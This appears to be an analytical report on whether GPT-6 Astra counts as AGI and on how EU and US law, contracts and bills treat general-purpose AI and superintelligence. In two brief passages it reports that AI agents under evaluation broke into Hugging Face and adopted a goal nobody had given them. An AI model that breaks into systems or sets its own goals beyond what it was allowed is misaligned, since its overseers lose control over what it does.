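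AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Society finds no generally accepted test of AGI, and nobody has run some of the proposed tests on Astra. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

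The comparison also includes ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg's examples include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are at least relevant to the video game task. The screenplay seems a strange requirement for a system meant to match a well-educated adult, because very few such adults could write one.

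The Society warns against giving one model credit for another's work. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is some evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence about whether the model it released is AGI.

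Aguilera Briones had published a framework for judging such claims in June, before Astra existed. It rates a definition on five criteria, with no total score: whether competent judges could agree on the result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether its position on autonomy is clear, how precisely it states the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning is stable over time. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

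The task-performance definition was the only one that had supported a claim that AGI had arrived, but it got the lowest rating on four of the five criteria. Its weakness is that the person making the claim can choose the tasks, so AGI is easiest to announce under this definition and disputes about it are hardest to settle. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions were each rated high on three criteria.

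Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made some of the evidence behind the framework's conclusions outdated. Applying the same kinds of definition to Astra gives roughly the following.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many cognitive tasks | Near-perfect scores on several hard tests | Met, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Beats people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, and no measure of how many jobs it could do | Not shown |
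| Matches a well-educated adult across all mental abilities | No published AGI Score | Unknown |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than the typical player on 96% of levels | Met for one kind of game |

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and the "Levels of AGI" grid define "competent" differently. The Forrester report concludes that "competent AGI" is now arriving, and describes it as acting effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. The grid's "Competent" level covers most non-physical tasks, so a system could easily meet Forrester's description and still fall well short of that level.

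### The argument that AGI was already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that existing models already had general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes their argument. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argue that it is fair to judge models as we judge other people, by what they say and do, because we never look inside people's heads to check that they understand. They add that some models now perform like human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

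Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date even earlier, telling Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Musser notes that human language works differently, since people who lose it through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts the difference and thinks language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in these models.

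The *Nature* article also answers objections, and philosophers commenting at Daily Nous found several of the answers too quick. One objection is that language models never set their own goals. The article replies that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner responds that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals when circumstances change, which the oracle example doesn't address. The factual part of the objection has since become weaker, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face adopted at least an intermediate goal that nobody had given them.

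Another objection is that intelligence requires a body. The authors answer that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Conner points out that Hawking still had a body. Hawking's example shows that a thinker can manage with very little movement, but he had already learned about the world by living in it. Daniel Story argues that the authors are inconsistent because they define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it human-centred bias to include tasks that involve moving about.

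Tim Maudlin rejects any inference from behaviour to intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that we are entitled to consider how a system produces its answers, just as a shopper who knows that someone is selling wax fruit is entitled to look more closely at an apple. This is a good objection to equating intelligence with behaviour. It matters much less for risk, because a system that takes over a company's network does the same damage whether or not it really understands the network.

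### Bodies and world models

A more technical version of the doubts about bodies applies directly to multimodal models. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that joining networks for text, images and other kinds of data doesn't produce an understanding of the physical world. Researchers had trained a model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found they could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which suggested that it had learned a model of the game. Spiegel replies that Othello can be reduced to symbols and played with pen and paper, but a physical task like sweeping a floor can't. He proposes starting with a system that acts in an environment, and expects its handling of sight and language to develop from that.

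Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long made a related case against language models. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and wants systems that predict the consequences of their actions in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. He has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time will accumulate errors. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of sending an answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

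$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With one such error in every 1,000 tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

The results on computer use count against this last argument. Under the formula, an agent could usually succeed at 40 minutes of work only if its errors were extraordinarily rare. It is more likely that the agent can repair many of them. It receives the new screen after each action, so if it has opened the wrong menu, it can go back. Agents still fail at long tasks fairly often, and the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had to watch over GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

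Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the stronger claim that language models cannot build models of a world. In its notes, Astra recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions had to come next, using a shorthand it had invented for the game. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs to navigate a maze, fight guards and predict where patrols would go, and checked its predictions against what happened. This comes close to meeting the test for a world model described in *Nature*, which is the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models, called Astra's use of them "extraordinarily vindicating", as quoted by gleem in the physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

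This does little to weaken Spiegel's argument. The games are more like Othello than like a dirty floor, since each has exact positions and fixed rules. Astra succeeded by turning them into symbols, which Spiegel says is possible in such worlds.

Vision is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Live Science, Astra scores 95.9 per cent on BenchCAD, which requires a model to reconstruct three-dimensional objects as design code. That suggests a large improvement in spatial reasoning, although the two tests are different and design code again consists of exact symbols. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, cites research attributing poor spatial reasoning to training mostly on one kind of data. He suspects the weakness may be temporary, as chatbots' trouble with arithmetic was.

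OpenAI isn't relying on adding more modalities to reach AGI. It gave up video generation in the spring of 2026, and Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". He later explained the decision on video mainly by the need for focus and the shortage of computing power, so it isn't evidence that video would have taught the models nothing.

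Robotics offers the least support for claims that AGI has arrived. The AGI Society lists software, science and office work among the fields in which Astra has been evaluated, but not robot control. In January 2026 Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "nearly here", a year after saying it was around the corner (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*). According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky had already predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Models can now discuss Shakespeare at length. Greasing a car is irrelevant under a definition of AGI limited to cognitive work, but it still matters under OpenAI's charter, which doesn't exclude manual work.

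### What would change people's minds

The argument in *Nature* would be weaker if researchers found ordinary mental tasks that most people manage and the best models keep failing. New versions of the ARC-AGI tests have been a good way to find such tasks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention, and if Astra's successors scored near zero on puzzles that untrained people could solve, the 99.9 per cent score would look like mastery of one kind of game. Testing a model and a representative sample of adults on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would be more informative still. Poor results with robots would probably not weaken the argument, because it already excludes physical movement.

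The most useful evidence on whether models meet the economic definition of AGI would come from ordinary jobs. Researchers could draw a random sample of occupations, spend several months giving AI agents the same work as new employees, and count how often a person had to step in. Success across most of the sample would be hard to dismiss as the result of optimizing models for benchmarks.

Halperin would look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. He expects each percentage point of extra economic growth to raise them by about a point, so rates near 10 per cent would suggest that investors expected AI to transform the economy. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites a study in which long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors may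 be wrong, and growth is only an indirect measure of what a system can do.

Spiegel's and LeCun's claims could be tested with a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Success alone wouldn't settle the question, because a robot that had practised in thousands of other kitchens would support Spiegel's view that understanding comes from acting in the world. A better experiment would give two robots the same small amount of practice, with only one of them controlled by a model already trained on text, images and video. If that robot learned new chores much faster, multimodal training would have taught the model something about the physical world. If it learned no faster, Astra's successors might keep improving at office work and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

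## How European law covers multimodal models without defining AGI

The European Union's AI Act contains no test for AGI. It places duties on companies that develop "general-purpose" AI models, a category that includes many existing systems, and it bans or restricts certain uses of AI regardless of the model used. European regulators can therefore act on GPT-6 Astra, or on an app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs, without deciding whether AGI exists.

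Leaving AGI undefined avoids a practical problem. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by them. Experts also disagree about what AGI means. But the EU's legislators still had to separate general models from narrow ones, and they drew the line in a very different place from AGI researchers.

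The rules on uses are taking effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It also added a ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### What counts as general-purpose

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition has no human benchmark, so a model can qualify without matching human ability at anything.

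A developer can't easily tell what "significant" or "a wide range" means, so in July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a working test. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as one multiplication, and if it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold ten times lower, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The test is only an "indicative criterion" (PPC Land, 2025), so a model that exceeds the threshold can still fall outside the category if it does only a narrow set of tasks.

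The test classifies a large image generator as general-purpose, although the "Levels of AGI" grid lists image generators as narrow AI. Both classifications are reasonable. An image generator produces one kind of output, but people can use it for advertising, architecture, medical teaching or abuse, and a regulator has good reason to care about that variety of uses.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a second threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP, poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its number of users and the kinds of data it takes in and produces. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation, transparency and copyright, according to CADE Project's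 *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the European Commission. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks.

### Three invented models

Engineers estimate the computation $C$ needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

When the network processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For an image generator with 12 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

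$$6 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 1.44 \times 10^{23}$$

The table compares this generator with a voice cloner and a general assistant, both also invented.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Against the general-purpose line | Against the systemic-risk line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloner | 1 billion | 500 billion | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 33 times too small | 3,300 times too small |
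| Image generator | 12 billion | 2 trillion | $1.44 \times 10^{23}$ | Just over | About 70 times too small |
| General assistant | 400 billion | 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 360 times over | 3.6 times over |

The assistant's developer has to assess systemic risks, but the image generator's developer does not, even though generators of that kind are used for much of the sexual abuse involving synthetic images. The voice cloner falls outside the category. Real cloners may be further below the $10^{23}$ FLOP threshold than this one. Zyphra's uses about 100 million parameters for each token, so it would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 11 times as many as the assistant in the table was trained on.

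A developer can also easily fall below the first threshold without intending to. At 1,024 tokens per image, 2 trillion tokens is about 2 billion images. If the developer trained the generator on half as many, the computation would be $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the working paper but below the one the Commission adopted. The generator would probably be almost as good at making fake nude images as one trained on all 2 billion.

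People who adapt an existing model seldom come near either threshold. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the generator in the table, a third is $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and retraining it on a few thousand pornographic pictures would take a tiny fraction of that.

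The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law relies on a stand-in that does not match its real goal. Training computation is a useful stand-in because a company can estimate it before training begins, and it leaves much less room for dispute than intelligence does. It is also a fair guide to some dangerous abilities, since the models that are best at attacking networks are among the most expensive to develop. But it is a poor guide to harm from synthetic images, which depends far more on who has the tool and what the operator lets them do with it. It will also become a worse guide to ability as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. The Commission can amend the thresholds without a new law, but someone has to notice in time that they need amending.

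Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to include image generators would not help much. Hundreds of modest models would then need the same evaluations as Astra, and the people who run undressing websites would still be using adapted copies of such models. A rule about the use itself is better suited to that harm.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify which systemic risks a company must look for. A Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025, names four that every company signing its safety chapter has to assess:

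- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model might help someone carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control.** People might become unable to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model might make large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems possible.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model might distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

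None of the four requires a decision about AGI, in keeping with Shah and colleagues' focus on specific abilities.

The systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP works well for cyber offence but badly for harmful manipulation, because persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on a model's size. A model well below the threshold might persuade people almost as effectively as one above it, yet its developer would have no duty to check. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation also leaves out telephone fraud that targets pensioners one at a time.

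The Code names biological risk, but its coverage has a different gap. A model trained only on DNA can't produce language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the working test for a general-purpose model, however much computation its training took. The Code therefore probably doesn't cover a genome model that designs a virus for a trained team, though it can cover a general assistant that gives a novice laboratory advice.

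The drafters' choice of four risks caused a dispute. Early drafts also required companies to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that they had never meant assessing such risks to be optional. The final Code calls for companies to consider a broader range of possible risks, including those from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but largely lets each company judge whether any of them is systemic for its model.

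The Act's text gives both sides some support. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which the European Commission lists alongside safety and loss of control. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small models produce discriminatory output too, and small image generators are used to make fake nude images of real people, so it is hard to call these risks specific to models like Astra. The narrow list fits this requirement better. The critics' worry is still reasonable, because a biased model does more damage when hundreds of millions of people use it, and its developer is best placed to find the bias.

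The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, as PPC Land reported. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must show by other means that it does. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that companies that sign can rely on a code the Commission has judged adequate, but noted that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a legal presumption of compliance.

How far the duties apply before release is also unclear. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion could cover agents under evaluation, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

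### The ban on nudification tools

The new ban has no compute threshold. It covers AI systems that produce "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

Under the ban, a company may not put a system on the market if it is meant to produce such material. It also may not do so if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second rule matters most for general assistants, because their developers can say they never intended them for pornography. A company that lets millions of users edit photographs can easily foresee that some will ask for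 such material.

The regulation suggests several safeguards, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. A single image that gets past them doesn't necessarily put a company in breach, but a company is in breach if it learns of a method that reliably bypasses the filter and does nothing.

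Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says the ban is "not a strict prohibition" and concerns a system's purpose and use, according to *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026). The text supports this reading, because it expressly allows developers to go on building systems technically able to make such images. By contrast, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the ban, says the aim was to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

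The definition of intimate material is narrow. The recitals, which explain how to interpret the regulation, limit it to realistic depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or of explicit sexual activity. They exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. The ban followed the outcry over Grok, but many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. If they showed nothing more, an identical picture would fall outside the ban today. So would a fake image of a Muslim woman without her hijab, which a researcher told Soares some women would experience as a serious violation. A ban on every unwelcome picture would also have covered satire and clothing apps, so legislators had a reason to limit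 it. But they based the limit on how much skin a picture shows, even though the harm comes largely from humiliation.

The victim must also be identifiable, for example by face, name or location. This is easy to show when classmates recognise a girl in a picture, but harder when someone has altered her face.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* describes the ban more broadly, as applying to anyone who uses such apps for this purpose. A boy at home who uses a website to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude therefore appears to fall outside the ban, although the website itself is covered. Criminal law, which the regulation leaves unchanged, may still apply to him. Leaving such cases to criminal law is sensible for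 a product-safety law, as long as criminal law does cover them.

### The first day of enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing website with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. That may be less than it earns in a month or two, so an order to take the service off the market would matter more.

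On 2 December the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times (2026). It also published draft guidelines on applying the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation looked at ten of the most popular undressing websites in the EU and found nine still online that day. Heute's *Trotz Verbot* (2026) reports that the ten sites received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid exposing anyone, the researchers tested the sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. They found no effective protection. Nine of the ten dealt with consent only in their terms of use, although services intended for intimate images are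 expected under the regulation to collect reliable proof of it.

One day is too short to judge the ban, and sites hosted outside Europe will always be difficult to close. It is more worrying that some countries had nobody to enforce the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that the AI Act required by August 2025, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News. Small websites are mostly the responsibility of these national authorities.

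The EU's AI Office is responsible for systems built into very large online platforms, and for most systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore oversees chatbots like Grok on X, and it can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties. If a national authority asks it to look into such a case, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, though the Grok images spread within days.

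Regulators may get quicker results by putting pressure on the companies that undressing websites depend on. According to Heute, all ten sites used services from Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. A site can quickly move to another country but can't easily replace its card payments. The ban applies to the providers and deployers of AI systems, not to payment firms, so pressure on those firms would have to come from other laws or their own rules.

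### Marks that machines can read

Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers of any system that generates synthetic sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. The duty began in August 2026 for new systems, and those already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, again with lower limits for smaller firms.

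The marking duty is the only rule discussed here that plainly covers the small voice cloner. It is the same for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 400 billion, and no one needs to establish how general the model is. The text Jarovsky quotes requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. It also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. Brightening a photograph needs no mark and replacing the person in it does, but there will be many disputes about edits in between.

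People who use AI must also disclose deepfakes to their audience, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. The Commission's guidelines cover both duties but are not binding. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that a companion code on marking has a narrower scope.

Marks would let a social network detect a fake celebrity in an advertisement at once if the scammer used an ordinary commercial generator and left the mark in place. But a criminal can download a model and remove the marking code, so a missing mark doesn't prove that content is real. If people came to assume that it did, marks could make unmarked fakes more convincing.

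Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice can't hear a machine-readable mark in the audio, and the telephone line may distort it. Their phone or network would have to check for the mark, but Article 50 doesn't require either to do so.

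## How American contracts, orders and bills use AGI and superintelligence

The European Union left AGI out of its law. In the United States, the term has appeared in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI and in a defence statute. The executive branch now officially calls AI of any kind "super intelligence", while members of Congress are trying to ban superintelligence in the older sense used by researchers. The consequences tied to these terms range from a quarterly committee meeting to 20 years in prison, and a vague definition matters much more in some of the documents than in others.

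### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the later versions of this clause. At first the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which described systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI later explained that its own board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a definition it had written itself.

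The clause was meant to keep AGI out of ordinary commerce. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their agreed capped return, and saying "bye" to them.

In December 2024 The Information reported on a test for AGI in OpenAI and Microsoft's undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The test makes sense as a term in an investment deal, though it is absurd as a description of intelligence, because it stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI early and leaving Microsoft unpaid. The reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned, so someone would still have had to make a forecast. OpenAI would have had reason to make it high,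 and Microsoft to make it low.

They changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. A positive finding would have ended three things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.
- The sharing of revenue between the companies.
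- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI; they ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. The announcement doesn't define AGI or specify who would sit on the panel. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computation, which the companies could measure.

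In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both infer from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

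| Version | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, the only public one | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not public | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Not public | An expert panel, after OpenAI declared AGI | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
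| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

Each revision after 2023 made the contract depend less on AGI, and the last one replaced the term with calendar dates and a sum of money. Both companies could afford good lawyers and had strong reasons to find a workable definition, so their choice is some evidence that the term is hard to use in a contract. But they may have wanted a new deal for other reasons.

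In September, about four months after the change, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that it had done so would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's exclusivity would have depended on the panel's decision. Under the changed terms, his opinion had no effect on the companies' obligations to each other.

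### A Pentagon committee for AGI

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, had called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket. The committee's duties still include AGI.

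AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section's text, which mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) four times but never defines it. Its list of definitions has only two entries, "artificial intelligence", with a definition taken from an earlier defence law, and "innovation ecosystem". The committee must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether America's adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against them if they use it.

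The missing definition does little harm to most of this work, because misjudging whether a system approaches AGI carries no prison sentence and planning for AGI doesn't require an exact boundary. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems may cause more trouble. Congress passed the law in December 2025, nine months before GPT-6 Astra. If "existing" refers to that month, the policy probably covers Astra. If it refers to whatever exists when the committee meets, the policy stops covering each new model as soon as it is released.

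It is also unclear whether the committee's work covers systems the Pentagon may already use. Two of its duties, including a strategy for letting people override AI, cover "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", which the section also leaves undefined. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) paraphrase this as advanced AI and AGI. In European law, however, "general-purpose" covers many ordinary models. The committee's strategy for human control could concentrate on future systems if it adopts the commentary's reading, but would have to cover chatbots if it follows European usage.

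As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. They add that this isn't necessarily alarming, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, for a staff briefing on his plans for the committee.

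The committee must meet at least every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of that report must be public. The law dissolves the committee 11 months after that deadline. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who are senior enough to change policy but may be too busy to do the work. Basumallik and colleagues worry that they will delegate it to people who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements. The department's leadership doesn't seem inclined to caution either. In a January memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

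In another part of the same law, Congress did define its terms. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, meaning those that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, excluding systems still in research or testing. That threshold can be checked, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, so even a precise definition can leave out the most important systems.

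### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake" and that American documents would say "super" instead. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that aren't statutes. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The order places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties, though Trump later posted that the White House considers anyone who keeps saying "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the government's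 technical guidance on AI, has announced it is changing its vocabulary.

For now the new term, "super intelligence", has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, so the new term includes spam filters.

The order could have a larger effect through the legal definition it requires. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence", an assessment of whether it should modify, expand or replace the present definition of AI, and a list of changes to other statutes. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. The adviser could therefore have met the deadline without anyone outside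 the White House seeing the text.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and a change would affect every law that relies on it. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout the statute book with a term reserved for systems more capable than people, a duty that now covers software for screening job applicants might lapse without anyone having debated it. A wider definition could extend these laws to programs that nobody had thought of as AI.

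The new vocabulary has already confused the political debate. In the same UN speech, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Common Dreams thought he didn't know the word's technical meaning, and he may have meant only that he supports the AI industry. The next day Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, warned that superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people" and complained that Trump wanted to encourage it. Casar was talking about a machine that doesn't yet exist, while the word in Trump's sense covers systems that hospitals and banks already use.

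On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six companies also signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Although its title uses the new name, its commitments on internal controls and outside audits apply to companies training and deploying "frontier models", a term engineers already used for the most advanced models.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Casar was defending the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September. According to The Standard, the bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions have gone to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

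The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and systems that show certain warning signs of it. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them.

The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a two-part definition of artificial superintelligence. A system qualifies if its cognitive abilities exceed those of humans "across most domains", or if it is powerful enough to "destroy or disempower humanity", for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

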